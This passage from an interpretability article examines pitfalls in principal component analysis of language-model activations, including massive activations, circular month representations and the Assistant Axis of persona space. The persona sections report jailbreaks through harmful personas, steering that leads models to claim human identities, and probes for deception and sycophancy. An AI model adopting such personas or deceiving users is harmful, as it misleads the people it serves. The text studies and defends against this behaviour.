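| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 99.7% |

In Llama-3.1-8B, the start marker accounts for almost all of PC1's dominance. If the researcher doesn't add the marker, dropping the first token barely reduces that dominance, presumably because later tokens also develop massive activations. In Qwen-2.5-7B, PC1 dominates even without the first token. Filtering tokens by the length of their activation vectors can catch such cases. When Delisle and Tan removed the 0.8 percent of tokens whose activations in layer 7 of Qwen3-8B, a related model, were more than five times as long as the median, PC1's share of the variance fell from 99.7 to 2.9 percent.

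### The error that PC1 hides

Researchers often judge an SAE by how much of the variance its reconstructions explain. Let w be PC1's share of the variance, U₁ the fraction of the variance along PC1 that the SAE leaves unexplained, and U₂ the fraction it leaves unexplained everywhere else. The total unexplained fraction is the weighted average

U = wU₁ + (1 − w)U₂

SAEs rebuild PC1 almost perfectly, so the first term is close to zero. Dividing by U(1 − w) then gives

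U₂/U ≈ 1/(1 − w)

In the nine models where Delisle and Tan checked this formula, it was accurate to within 0.2 percent.

In Qwen-2.5-7B, PC1's share of the variance, w, is 99.888 percent. Out of 10,000 units of variance, only 11.2 lie outside PC1. The SAE leaves 3.7 units unexplained, so it explains 99.96 percent of the total. But almost all of these unexplained units lie outside PC1, where they make up 33 percent of the variance. The unexplained share is therefore about 890 times larger outside PC1 than it is overall. The factor is 32 for GPT-2 and 3.3 for Gemma-2-9B.

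### Why SAEs split PC1 differently on each run

A dominant PC1 makes SAE runs disagree most about the features that seem most important. The main SAEs in this study can use up to 64 features per token, with no penalty on how active each one is. Such an SAE could represent PC1 with one feature that points along it, or with two features whose directions are 0.5v + 0.87u and 0.5v − 0.87u, where v is PC1 and u is any direction at right angles to it. The parts along u cancel, so the sum is v. Infinitely many choices of u rebuild PC1 equally well, so each run can settle on a different set of features. Delisle and Tan found between 38 and 106 features of this kind in each model's SAE.

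Researchers often rank features by how much removing each one worsens the model's predictions. Removing one of the two features above leaves half of v and an uncancelled −0.87u. The uncancelled part is very large because activity along PC1 is very large. In four models, removing only the parts of the top features that lie outside PC1 worsened predictions 88 to 100 percent as much as removing the features entirely.

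The top-ranked features were therefore mostly products of the random initialization. In five models, an average of 44 to 48 of the top 50 features had no match in another run, compared with 19 to 27 of 50 random features. A penalty on total activity should help, because the two tilted features need twice the total activity of a single aligned one. In GPT-2, adding this penalty raised the proportion of the top 50 with a match from 6 to 95 percent and changed reconstruction error by less than 1 percent.

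Delisle and Tan propose removing PC1 from the activations before training the SAE, then adding it back to the reconstruction. In the seven affected models, this raised the proportion of top features with a match from 4–40 percent to 73–99.5 percent. In Qwen-2.5-7B, the unexplained variance outside PC1 fell from 33 to 22 percent, because the SAE no longer used about 63 of its 64 features for PC1 at tokens with massive activations. In the other models, this error fell by less than 5 percent.

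The new ranking also led to more useful features in some models. The researchers edited five top features to switch a model's preferred verb between "is" and "are" when the subject of a sentence changed. The new ranking raised the success rate from zero to 38 percent in Pythia-1.4B, but the rate stayed at about 64 percent in Gemma-2-2B. Removing PC1 did little for reproducibility across all features, since only 44 to 68 percent of them had a match afterwards.

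### One mechanism without the expected content

A researcher might find that PC1 holds 99.9 percent of the variance in Qwen-2.5-7B and name it after some difference between the prompts. PC1 does seem to matter, because the model's prediction loss rose from 2.6 to 8.4 when Delisle and Tan replaced every token's projection on it with the overall average. Removing a random direction left the loss at 2.6.

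PC1 contains almost no information about the text's content. The researchers trained simple classifiers to recognise sentiment, news topics and emotions in four data sets. With PC1 alone, average accuracy was 38 to 40 percent across eight models, compared with about 35 percent for random guessing. The full activations gave 79 to 86 percent, and removing PC1 from them changed accuracy by less than 0.2 percentage points.

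In Llama-3.1-8B, replacing every projection with the overall average raised the loss from 2.6 to 4.6. Replacing each projection with the average for its token's position left the loss at 2.6, so only the part that depends on position affected the loss. In Qwen-2.5-7B, the position averages still gave a loss of 4.4, probably because massive activations there also occur at later tokens, whose positions vary.

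The evidence for a single mechanism is stronger here than for most directions researchers have named. Researchers know the trigger, the blocks that write the values and the heads that use them, and deleting one block's output can remove both the dominant direction and the attention sinks. But in Pythia 410M and Qwen2 7B, massive activations build up in several stages, and Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues had to delete all of those stages to eliminate the effect on the leading direction. Even when one block is responsible, finding the mechanism behind a component does not justify interpreting it as honesty, sentiment or any other content.

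### Checks before naming a component

The first check is to compare the length of the longest activations with the median length, and to correlate length with the projection on PC1. In Pythia-1.4B, this correlation exceeds 0.999. *Falsehood and Impossibility Are Different Directions in an AI's Representation of Language* (2026) describes this check and a second PCA run after scaling every activation to length one.

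Researchers can then repeat PCA without the first token, special tokens, or activations with unusually large norms. The norm cutoff needs checking at each layer. In layer 30 of Qwen3-8B, a cutoff of 20 times the median norm removed nothing and left PC1 at 75 percent of the variance, while a cutoff of 10 times the median reduced it to 8 percent.

Averaging over all the tokens in a prompt doesn't solve the problem. If only the first token has a value of 2,000, it adds 100 to the average for a 20-token prompt and 50 for a 40-token prompt. PC1 may then track prompt length.

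Dropping tokens also fails when a dimension has large values at most tokens. Sun, Chen and colleagues found such dimensions in two LLaMA2 models, and none of them were the dimensions with massive activations. Rescaling the dimensions or limiting their extreme values helps in this case. *Latent Performance Profiling of Large Language Models* (2026) limited the five dimensions with the highest variance to three standard deviations from their means. In its sample, the largest dimension held only about 9 percent of the variance on average, so the problem isn't equally severe in every data set. Measures other than PCA need the same care, since *All Bark and No Bite* (2021) found that a few dimensions dominate the cosine similarity between tokens.

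Comparing layers can reveal where a component comes from. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) reports that massive activations appear abruptly in one layer and then keep a stable direction. A PC1 that jumps in an early layer and shrinks near the output is therefore suspect, especially if a few activations become much longer at the same layer where PC1 jumps.

Comparing with an untrained network of the same architecture shows how much of a component comes from the text and the architecture alone. Massive activations pass this check, because training creates them. The result also depends on what the researcher measures. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) found in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* that automatic descriptions of SAE features often scored about as well for random networks as for trained ones, although the random networks'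 features mostly responded to one or a few specific tokens. In *SAEBench* (2025), however, SAEs from a trained model did clearly better than SAEs from a random one on most tests that used labelled data.

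## How one smooth variable spreads over several components

A single variable can produce several principal components, so the components do not necessarily have separate causes. This usually happens when inputs lie along a continuum, such as the months of the year or places on a map, and neighbouring inputs have similar activations.

### The twelve months

Suppose a layer has twelve neurons, each equal to 1 for six consecutive months and 0 for the other six. The first is active from January to June, the second from February to July, and so on round the year. The month alone determines the activation. Two months that are d months apart share 6 − d active neurons. Centring subtracts 0.5 from every entry, so the inner product of the two centred activations is 3 − d.

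| Months apart | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inner product | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | −1 | −2 | −3 |

Let G be the matrix of these inner products, with a row and a column for each month. G is circulant, meaning each row is the row above shifted one place to the right, with the last entry moved to the front. The months' projections on a principal component form a vector v that satisfies Gv = λv, and a component with a larger λ explains more variance.

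Any wave that fits into the year a whole number of times solves this equation. Take vⱼ = cos(kj), where j numbers the months. Row i of Gv adds up G(d)cos(k(i + d)) over all the months ahead of month i and behind it. Since cos(k(i + d)) = cos(ki)cos(kd) − sin(ki)sin(kd), and the sine terms for the months ahead cancel those for the months behind, the result is

cos(ki) × Σ_d G(d)cos(kd)

This is the original wave multiplied by a constant, which is λ. A sine wave of the same frequency gives the same λ, so the components come in pairs with equal variance. (The fastest possible wave, which alternates from month to month, has no partner.)

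| Waves per year | Components | Variance share of each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 41.5% |
| 3 | 2 | 5.6% |
| 5 | 2 | 3.0% |

One variable has produced six components. Plotting the first two against each other puts the months on a circle. Any rotation of these two axes within their plane fits equally well, so PC1 could run from winter to summer in one sample and from April to October in another. A researcher might mistakenly report the two components as separate features, "winter against summer" and "spring against autumn".

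Checking tetrads would not prevent this mistake. Across the twelve months, two neurons whose active periods start d months apart correlate at 1 − d/3. For the first four neurons, the three tetrad products are 0.44, 0.11 and 0. These are unequal, which rules out a single common factor under Spearman's model, where each score must change linearly with the factor. These neurons switch on and then off during the year, so a linear model needs several factors to describe them.

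### Migrations read from maps

Geneticists learned about this problem from maps of principal components. From 1978, Luca Cavalli-Sforza and colleagues used PCA to summarise how gene frequencies varied across continents, and mapped each component. They interpreted the gradients and waves on these maps as traces of particular migrations.

In 2008, Novembre and Stephens showed in *Interpreting principal components analyses of spatial population genetic variation* that such maps can arise without any such event. They simulated populations on a 31-by-31 grid that exchanged migrants only with their neighbours, at a constant rate. In ten runs, PC1 was always a gradient across the grid and PC2 a gradient at right angles to it. PC3 was typically saddle-shaped, and PC4 was typically a mound or a bowl. Four of these independent runs had a PC1 gradient along the same diagonal, so finding the same pattern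 in two data sets is weak evidence that the same event shaped both.

This happens because genetic similarity falls with distance, just as similarity between months does. On a line with two ends, the waves do not have to join up. PC1 is roughly half a wave (cos θ), high at one end and low at the other, and PC2 is roughly a full wave (cos 2θ), high at both ends and low in the middle. Because cos 2θ = 2cos²θ − 1, PC2 is nearly a quadratic function of PC1, and plotting one against the other gives a horseshoe. The two components are uncorrelated, even though position along the line determines both. Park (2024), in *Physical meaning of principal component analysis for classical lattice systems*, derives the same connection between components and waves for physical systems on a regular grid.

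The horseshoe also appears in genetic data from real animals. Greenish warblers live in a ring around the Tibetan plateau but do not interbreed where the two ends of the ring meet, so genetically their range is a line. When Novembre and Stephens ran PCA on the birds' genetic markers, PC1 followed position along this line and PC2 followed distance from its midpoint.

The number of significant components is a poor guide to the number of distinct groups in such data. Novembre and Stephens sampled 50 individuals from a simulated line of 100 populations and found 12 significant components with a standard test. When populations are separate and well mixed, and there is enough data, the number of significant components is one less than the number of populations. A researcher who applied that rule here would have reported 13 distinct groups, although the line had no divisions.

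*A Genealogical Interpretation of Principal Components Analysis* (McVean, 2009) shows that each individual's expected position in a genetic PCA plot depends only on the average time since each pair of individuals last shared an ancestor. Two histories with the same average times therefore give the same expected plot. For example, two populations that steadily exchange a few migrants can look like two that split in the past and have had no contact since. The same limit applies to neural network activations. The inner products between the activations for different inputs determine all their projections, so no PCA plot can separate two mechanisms that produce the same inner products.

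McVean also found that uneven sampling distorts the components. Nine populations on a square grid kept that arrangement in the plot when each contributed equally, but the grid became warped when some contributed more than others. A set of prompts with many examples from one part of a continuum and few from another could distort a plot of activations in the same way.

### Waves from shifted signals and random walks

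PCA can also produce oscillating components from data that contain no oscillations. *Phantom oscillations in principal component analysis* (Shinn, 2023) shows this for recordings that are smooth in time or space, and for signals that have the same shape but start at different times. For example, if a neuron fires one short burst per trial, sooner in some trials than in others, the components oscillate even though no single trial does.

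A simple version in a blog post by Konstantin (2012) takes one list of random steps and makes 1,000 copies, each shifted by a random amount, with the end wrapping round to the start. Because every shift is equally likely, the covariance between two positions depends only on how far apart they are. The covariance matrix is therefore circulant again, and the leading components are sines and cosines, whatever the original list was.

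Dyer and Kording (2023) point out in *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best*, a commentary on Shinn's work, that very different data sets can therefore have similar components. More flexible methods have the same weakness. The commentary mentions jPCA, a variant of PCA that looks for rotations in neural activity and can find them where none exist.

Even a random walk, which has no preferred direction, has smooth projections onto its principal components. *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training* (2018) simulated 1,000 random steps in 10,000 dimensions. The projection on the kth component followed cos(πkt/n), where t is the step and n is the number of steps. For a long walk, the share of variance falls as 1/k², which gives about 61 percent for PC1, 15 percent for PC2 and 7 percent for PC3.

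This matters for PCA over the course of training, or over one token's activation from layer to layer. If the layers' outputs were unrelated and similar in size, the activation would take a random walk, and we would expect a PC1 that changes steadily with depth and holds 60 percent of the variance. Finding such a PC1 would therefore not be evidence that the network moves towards anything.

### Months, years and states in language models

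Language models do arrange months in a circle, and years along a curve. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, trace these shapes to how often words occur near each other. They start with word embeddings, which give each word one fixed vector regardless of context. Let Pᵢⱼ be the probability that words i and j occur together, and Pᵢ and Pⱼ their separate probabilities. The normalised co-occurrence is

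Mᵢⱼ = (Pᵢⱼ − PᵢPⱼ) / ½(Pᵢⱼ + PᵢPⱼ)

which is zero for unrelated words and positive for words that occur together more often than chance. Embedding algorithms such as word2vec approximately learn the leading solutions of Mv = λv, so M determines the components of the embeddings.

The main assumption is translation symmetry, which means that Mᵢⱼ depends only on the distance between the two words along their continuum. January and March should then be as strongly associated as June and August. This makes the part of M that covers the months circulant, so Karkada and colleagues can derive the embedding geometry exactly. In Wikipedia, the association between months falls roughly exponentially with the interval between them. If the whole year has length 2 and σ is the distance over which the association falls by a factor of e (about 2.7), the amplitude of the waves that fit n times into the year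 is about

aₙ = √(2σ / (1 + σ²π²n²))

When σ is three months, or 0.5, each once-a-year component has about three times the variance of each twice-a-year one. The once-a-year components therefore come first and form the circle, and the faster ones bend it out of its plane in three-dimensional plots. Years, unlike months, do not repeat in a cycle, so their predicted curve is open, and its waves do not fit a whole number of times into the span of years.

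Karkada and colleagues compared these predictions with embeddings of 25,000 words trained on English Wikipedia and the internal activations of Gemma 2 2B. They estimated the rate of decay from the text. The predicted shapes closely matched those in both the embeddings and the activations. For the word embeddings, the theory also correctly predicted the relative sizes of the components, but usually not their absolute sizes.

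The exceptions have identifiable causes. In the word embeddings, "May" lies off the circle because it is also a verb, and the researchers left it out when computing the components. In Gemma, it joined the circle when the prompt made clear that the word was a month. The curve for years has kinks at the two world wars because Wikipedia has so many articles about them. For US states, the predicted components are slow waves across the map, but Gemma's PC1 mainly separated names with two tokens, such as New York, from the rest. The researchers left this component out of the comparison. Someone who didn't know what to look for could easily have given it a geographical meaning.

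Several waves together can also encode a position. Karkada and colleagues trained linear readouts to predict the year from the embeddings' leading components, and accuracy improved as they included more components. The extra components made the estimate of one variable more precise, much as adding faster waves to a Fourier series helps it approximate a straight line more closely.

### The circle without the months' own co-occurrences

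Karkada and colleagues tested whether the circle depends on the months occurring together in a regular pattern. They set M to zero for every pair of months, as if each pair occurred together exactly as often as chance predicts. This mimics removing every sentence that mentions two months. With 1,000-dimensional embeddings, the months (again without May) still formed a circle in the right order, and their inner products nearly matched the co-occurrence values that the researchers had deleted.

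The information came from other words. "Ski" occurs more often near "December" than near "August", and "beach" does the opposite. When the researchers kept only the twelve months and ten strongly seasonal words, the circle still formed. When they replaced the seasonal words with the number words from "one" to "seventeen", the months came out in the wrong order.

Karkada and colleagues explain this with a single latent variable, the time of year t, which affects many words at once. Each word i has a season tᵢ when it is most common:

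P(i | t) = P(i)[1 + g(t − tᵢ)]

Here g is highest at zero and averages zero over the year. If words are independent once t is fixed, averaging over the year gives

P(i, j) = P(i)P(j)[1 + K(tᵢ − tⱼ)]

where K depends only on how far apart the two seasons are. The translation symmetry then follows from the shared variable and needs no separate assumption. The variance of the seasonal components grows in proportion to the number of seasonal words, whereas deleting the months' co-occurrences always changes the same 144 entries of M. With enough seasonal words, the deletion hardly matters.

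This is close to Spearman's model, with the time of year in place of g. Unlike g, the time of year is cyclical, so PCA spreads it over at least two components. The experiments support a shared cause, since seasonal words restored the circle and number words did not. But the time of year is a variable in the world that influenced what people wrote, and a network need not have one internal variable for it.

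### Whether the model computes with the circle

The circle appears even in a table of word embeddings, which performs no calculations, so its presence in a language model is not enough to show that the model calculates with it. The model could still do so if the circle has a statistical origin, because training can build calculations on whatever structure the activations already have. Karkada and colleagues believe that models do use such shapes, and cite work on how a model decides where to break lines. They also found that in Gemma, when the context identifies "May" as a month, the arrangement of the months becomes more circular from layer to layer, which their theory of fixed embeddings does not explain.

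Month arithmetic shows why the two questions need separate answers. According to *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026), Llama works out which month comes six months after August by ordinary addition. In its proposed causal model, August becomes 8, adding 6 gives 14, and only the final step subtracts 12 and turns the resulting 2 into February. If this is right, the addition does not take place on the twelve-month circle, even if a PCA plot of the months shows one clearly.

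### A null simulation for smooth data

A researcher can still check whether a wave or a curve needs any explanation beyond smoothness. Parallel analysis is the wrong baseline for this. Shuffling each column destroys the similarity between neighbouring inputs, so every wave that rises above the noise passes as real structure. A better baseline keeps the smoothness and removes everything else:

1. Place the inputs along the continuum and measure how the average inner product of their activations falls with distance.
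2. Generate artificial activations at the same positions, with random entries whose covariance falls with distance in the same way.
3. Run PCA on the artificial activations, and repeat with many fresh draws.
4. Compare the shapes and variance shares of the real components with the range across the draws.

Because the simulation uses the same positions as the data, uneven sampling distorts both sets of components equally. The simulation will reproduce gradients, horseshoes and circles, so only other features count as findings, such as a sudden jump or a component much larger than in any of the simulated draws. The test is somewhat conservative because a real break in the data also makes similarity fall with distance, so the baseline partly includes it.

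The alternative is to remove the smooth part before looking for anything else. In *Correcting Principal Component Maps for Effects of Spatial Autocorrelation*, Frichot, Schoville and colleagues (2012) repeated the simulation of a line of 100 populations and added a model term for similarity that falls with distance. As they increased the distance over which this term acted, the third component went flat, then the second, then the first. They then simulated a barrier that had long divided the line in half. Ordinary PCA still gave a horseshoe, with a jump in PC1 at the barrier, while the corrected analysis gave two distinct clusters.

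For 418 people from 27 Asian populations, ordinary PCA showed a continuous horseshoe. The corrected analysis showed a Central Asian cluster and an East Asian cluster, with the Uyghur and Hazara samples in between. Frichot and colleagues chose the distance scale using a statistic that measures how well groups separate, so finding separate groups is less surprising than it looks. A researcher who applies this correction to activations should fix the scale in advance or report results for several scales.

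## The main axis of persona space and the choice of prompts behind it

The characters, or personas, that a language model can play do not come in a ready-made list, as the months of the year do. A researcher who wants to compare them has to write the list, so PC1 depends on the list as well as on the model. The best-known component of this kind is the Assistant Axis, which Lu, Gallagher and colleagues introduced in *The Assistant Axis* (2026). Developers train chatbots to play a helpful AI assistant by default, but instructions can make a model play other characters. In three open models, Lu and colleagues found that personas differ mainly in how much they resemble the default Assistant.

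### From roles to a first component

Lu and colleagues used the language model Claude Sonnet 4 to help list 275 roles, from consultant and gamer to oracle and hive. They gave each role five system prompts, which are instructions a model receives before a conversation starts. They also listed 240 questions that different characters should answer differently, such as how they view people who take credit for others' work. Each model answered every question under each of a role's five prompts, giving 1,200 responses per role.

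Another language model sorted the responses into those that played the role fully, those that showed some of its traits while still identifying as an AI, and those that didn't play it. Lu and colleagues averaged the activations over all the tokens of a role's responses, separately for full and partial role-playing, as long as there were at least ten responses. They then centred these averages, which they call role vectors, from the middle layer and ran PCA on them.

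| Model | Role vectors | Components needed for 70% of the variance | Lowest share PC1 could have |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B | 448 | 4 | 17.5% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 463 | 8 | 8.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 377 | 19 | 3.7% |

If k components hold 70 percent of the variance, the largest must hold at least 70/k percent, which is the figure in the last column. Lu and colleagues call persona space fairly low-dimensional, which fits Gemma better than Llama. Even so, Llama's minimum of 3.7 percent is well above the roughly 0.4 percent that PC1 would hold in a table of pure noise of the same size.

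The components of persona space together explained only 19 to 34 percent of the variance in 18,777 Assistant responses to prompts from a chat data set. Lu and colleagues suggest that the rest reflects the responses' content and syntax. PC1 over roles therefore need not be the main direction of variation in ordinary conversation.

Roles such as evaluator, reviewer and consultant are at one end of PC1, and bards, ghosts and tricksters are at the other. Lu and colleagues located the default Assistant by averaging activations from responses in which the model behaved normally. This average was within 3 percent of one end of the roles' range on PC1, but at least 27 percent away from both ends on each of the next nine components.

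They then subtracted the mean of all the fully role-playing vectors from the default activation and named the resulting contrast vector the Assistant Axis. Its cosine similarity with PC1 was above 0.71 at the middle layer of every model and above 0.60 at all layers. PC1 describes how roles differ from each other, while the contrast vector describes how the default differs from the average role.

### The case for a single mechanism

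PC1 is very similar across the three models, even though they come from different companies. The roles' loadings on it correlate above 0.92 for every pair of models. Later components are less similar. The second components of Qwen and Llama correlate at 0.89, but Gemma's correlates with theirs at less than 0.61.

Lu and colleagues also repeated the analysis with 240 traits instead of roles. For each trait, they took the average activation under prompts that encouraged it and subtracted the average under prompts that discouraged it. PC1 ran roughly from conscientious, methodical and calm to flippant, mercurial and bitter. Finding a similar first component with a second list is the same kind of evidence as the studies in which people took several intelligence test batteries, except that here the same researchers wrote both lists with the same helper model.

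Steering along the contrast vector changed behaviour as the interpretation predicts. Lu and colleagues prompted the models with 50 Assistant-like roles, such as lawyer and debugger, which the models usually play while saying they are AIs. Steering away from the Assistant made them more likely to adopt the character's identity. For example, Qwen claimed to have been born in São Paulo when prompted as an economist. Steering towards the Assistant made models resist jailbreaks that assign a harmful persona, which succeeded 65 to 89 percent of the time without steering.

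A gentler intervention, activation capping, acts only when the projection falls below a threshold τ:

h ← h − v · min(hᵀv − τ, 0)

If the projection hᵀv is above τ, the minimum is zero and h does not change; otherwise the formula raises the projection to τ. Capping activations in several layers of Qwen and Llama cut harmful responses to the jailbreaks by nearly 60 percent without lowering performance on four benchmarks.

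The axis also seems to exist before the training that turns a model into an assistant. The first three components of the base version of Gemma, when they were computed on the trained version's responses, had cosines of 0.93, 0.87 and 0.83 with the corresponding components of the trained version. Steering base models towards the Assistant made them complete "My job is to" more often with supportive professions, such as therapist or consultant, and less often with a religious purpose.

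Some readers draw strong conclusions from such results. Anthropic's *assistant axis*, a summary of the study, links Assistant-like behaviour to "one particular direction" in persona space. Beckmann and Butlin (2026) draw on persona research in *Where is the Mind?* to argue that a persona is a serious candidate to count as a mind in a language model. They write that researchers can now find "the mechanistic bases of coherent, repeatable personas".

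The evidence that the direction is useful and recurs across models is stronger than the evidence that it reflects one mechanism. All three models answered the same questions in the same roles. If those roles contrast sober professionals with theatrical creatures, that difference may be the first principal component in any model that represents it. The base model read text that already contained the difference, so an axis that tracked only the style of the text would appear there too. Steering along a direction shifts everything the direction combines, so its effects are consistent with either one variable or several.

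Lu and colleagues warn that PC1 may not be the Assistant Axis in every model. In Llama 3.1 70B, a close relative of one of the three main models, PC1 did not clearly separate Assistant-like roles, and the default activation did not lie at one end. Capping along PC1 also reduced harmful responses less than capping along the contrast vector did. They therefore recommend the contrast vector for finding the axis in other models. In the January abstract of *The Assistant Axis*, they call the axis the leading component of persona space, but in the conference version's abstract they place it only in the models' "activation space".

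### The axis as a sum of several properties

Roles near the Assistant end probably share several traits. A consultant or a reviewer tends to use a level tone and formal wording, stick to facts, and describe itself plainly, while a bard or a ghost tends to do none of these. The Assistant Axis may therefore combine several properties that the network represents separately. This is a hypothesis, and existing results provide only indirect evidence about it.

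Two correlated properties can produce one dominant component, as with the formal and technical prompts earlier, and here the researcher's list of roles can create the correlation. Suppose a network represents formality and factuality along perpendicular directions, each with a value of 1 or −1. A researcher writes 100 roles, of which 45 are formal and factual, 45 are informal and fanciful, 5 are formal and fanciful (a high priest, say), and 5 are informal and factual (a mechanic who talks in slang). The two properties correlate at 0.8, and PC1 holds 90 percent of the variance. If the researcher instead wrote 25 roles of each kind for the same network, the correlation would be zero, each direction would hold 50 percent of the variance, and no component would dominate.

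One of Lu and colleagues' own experiments suggests that a role affects harmfulness through something important besides its position on the axis. They had a model answer a harmless question in some role, then sent it a harmful request. The model's projection on the axis during the first answer correlated with its rate of harmful responses at 0.39 to 0.52, so the projection accounts for 15 to 27 percent of the variance in that rate. The angel and demon roles are about equally far from the Assistant, but the model gave harmful answers more often as a demon.

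Models also take on different identities when steered away from the Assistant. Qwen tended to claim to be human, Gemma tended to adopt non-human identities, and Llama did each equally often. When steered very strongly, the models wrote mystical, theatrical prose. Steering away from the Assistant can therefore produce several kinds of behaviour, and a model's position on the axis isn't enough to predict which one.

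In *Many Are My Names*, Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026) used SAEs to look for the parts of such an axis in a smaller model, Gemma-3-4B. They compared the default Assistant with four personas (a janitor, an English teacher, a factory robot and a dog) and with characters in stories, then steered with individual features to see what each one did. Some features made the text more literary, some changed its tone, and some brought in a subject such as heavy machinery. Others made a persona act like the Assistant, for example by offering help or calling itself an AI.

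To measure these effects, Danilov and colleagues built their own axis from the difference in means between Assistant and persona responses. They tested eleven literary features that brought out Assistant-like behaviour when suppressed. Each feature, at the layer where its effect was largest, moved activations towards the personas when strengthened and towards the Assistant when suppressed. The shifts were larger than those from random SAE features, after adjusting for how closely each feature's direction matched the axis. We would expect this if several features contribute to one direction.

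Personas also resembled the Assistant in more than one way, so which one ranks as most Assistant-like depends on the kind of resemblance measured. The English teacher was closest in tone and subject matter, but the robot most strongly expressed the features linked to the Assistant's identity and habits.

However, the same study contains evidence for a shared switch. Danilov and colleagues identified two early features that seem to move the model between a detached mode and an immersed one. One was active in 91 to 100 percent of the samples for each persona, but in only 8 percent of Assistant samples. If such a switch controls the other features, the axis could still have one main cause. The number of features doesn't show whether it does, because an SAE can split one variable into several. The experiment also used only four personas and emotional conversations in English, so a wider range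 of personas and conversations might give different results.

*The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (Yoo, Rozen and Harris, 2026) extracted the axis from Qwen3-32B in 31 languages and looked for SAE features with similar directions. In most languages, the Assistant end was close to features for explanatory phrasing, technical vocabulary and assessing requirements, and the other end was close to features for poetic language and painful memories. This is consistent with the axis being a sum of formality, factuality and tone, but the feature labels were generated automatically and are only roughly accurate. The only feature close to the other end in all 31 languages is labelled as detecting years and dates, which have no obvious connection to role-playing.

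### How the first component depends on the battery

The first principal component (PC1) of a set of personas depends on which personas are included. Similarly, a psychologist who gives ten vocabulary tests and two puzzles will probably get a first component that mostly reflects vocabulary. *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (2026) ran PCA on vectors for 171 emotions. PC1 held 27 percent of the variance and ran from cheerful to terrified, while PC2 held 13 percent and separated agitated emotions from calm ones. *Extracting Persona Subspaces Through Iterative Nullspace Projection For Modulation* (2026) used a range of personas, from refusing and frustrated ones to some that write in emoji or capitals. Its PC1 reflected how much the persona constrains behaviour, and its third component reflected style.

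The closest comparison to Lu and colleagues' trait analysis is *Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs* by Geng, Abend and colleagues (2026). They took 385 scales with opposite poles, such as warm and cold, from an online quiz in which volunteers rate fictional characters. They had Qwen 2.5-7B act out each pole in a set of scenarios, then computed each scale's direction as the difference between the average activations for its two poles.

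PC1 of these directions explained 37 percent of the variance and reflected intellectual competence, with scales such as factual–exaggerating, knowledgeable–ignorant and vague–precise. PC2 explained 22 percent and reflected social warmth, with scales such as friendly–unfriendly and cruel–kind. No other component reached 10 percent. Human ratings of the characters had a similar structure. Geng and colleagues computed the correlation between each pair of scales, once in the model and once in the human ratings. The two sets of correlations correlated at 0.77, and at 0.71 when pairs of near-synonyms were left out. They did not test whether the model uses this structure.

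The competence component resembles the contrast between analysts and tricksters in Lu and colleagues' role analysis. A good assistant is both warm and competent, but here the two qualities lie on separate, orthogonal components. In Lu and colleagues' trait analysis, Llama's PC1 ran from diplomatic and supportive to petty and bitter, which sounds at least as much like warmth as competence. The two studies used different models as well as different lists, so the lists may not explain all of the difference.

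These two components also help to interpret the cosine of 0.71 between PC1 and the contrast vector. A vector midway between two perpendicular directions has a cosine of about 0.71 with each, as in the example of formality and technicality. A value only slightly higher is therefore compatible with a second component that contributes almost as much as PC1 to the difference between the Assistant and the average role.

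Lu and colleagues' decision to keep partial role-playing may also have affected PC1. Gemma had 448 role vectors for 275 roles, so at least 173 roles had two vectors, one for full and one for partial role-playing. The minimum is 188 for Qwen and 102 for Llama. Many pairs of vectors therefore shared a role but differed in whether the model still identified as an AI. This may have increased the variance that reflects Assistant-likeness. Rerunning PCA on only the fully role-playing vectors would show how much this affected PC1.

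### Probes in persona coordinates

A persona component may help detect bad behaviour even if it is an aggregate. A linear probe is a classifier that predicts a property, such as whether a response is deceptive, from a weighted sum of activation entries. Probes often work on data like their training data but fail elsewhere, because they pick up accidental features of one data set. *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (Mahadik and Skapars, 2026) tests whether first projecting activations onto persona components reduces this problem.

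The researchers built one persona space for deception from eight deceptive personas (such as a spin doctor), seven honest ones (such as a fact checker) and a default assistant. They built a second space for sycophancy from five personas that flatter or give in to the user, five that don't, and a default. In both spaces, PC1 cleanly separated the harmful personas from the harmless ones, as expected, since the researchers chose the personas from two opposite groups. Testing whether the components work on data not used to build them is more informative.

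Mahadik and Skapars trained probes for deception and sycophancy on Llama 3.2-3B, using five data sets for each behaviour and training on one at a time. Probes that used only the first three persona components transferred better than probes on the full activations for most pairs of data sets. The gains were largest where the full-activation probes transferred badly. The three-component probes sometimes did worse on new examples from their training data set. Combining the deceptive and sycophantic personas into one space also improved many transfers between the two behaviours.

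Better transfer is compatible with a shared mechanism, but it could also occur because a probe with three inputs is far less able to fit accidental patterns than one with thousands. The probe should therefore be compared with probes that use other small sets of directions. Mahadik and Skapars included two such controls for the combined space, one using random directions and the other using the principal components of the data sets themselves.

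The sycophancy data sets formed two clusters. Ordinary probes transferred well within each cluster but poorly between them, and the persona components narrowed the gap. The deception data sets did not split this way. Mahadik and Skapars leave open whether such clusters reflect distinct personas in the model or how they constructed the axis.

### Re-drawing, balancing and splitting the prompts

The simplest check is to re-draw the prompts at random. Yoo and colleagues took 30 of the 275 roles and 50 of the 240 questions, and the resulting English axis had a cosine of 0.964 with the published one. Two independent English runs of this size had a cosine of 0.969 with each other. The contrast vector therefore depends little on which roles and questions are drawn from the lists. But a random subset keeps the balance of the original list, so in the example of the 100 roles it would reproduce the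 misleading PC1. A more demanding test takes roles from a new source, such as a census of occupations or the characters in a collection of novels.

Translating the prompts keeps the roles but changes all the wording. In Yoo and colleagues' study, the cosine with the English axis ranged from 0.911 for Spanish to 0.378 for Swahili. Sampling error explains little of the low Swahili figure, since the axes from two Swahili runs had a cosine of 0.886. Spearman's correction, which divides 0.378 by the geometric mean of the two reliabilities (0.886 and 0.969), raises it only to 0.41. Languages with less text on the web had axes less like the English one, though machine translation may account for some of the difference.

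The behavioural differences were smaller. Across nine languages, steering away from the Assistant along a language's own axis produced harmful answers an average of only 2.1 percentage points more often than steering along the English axis. This would make sense if the axes share a part that affects harmfulness and differ mostly in other respects.

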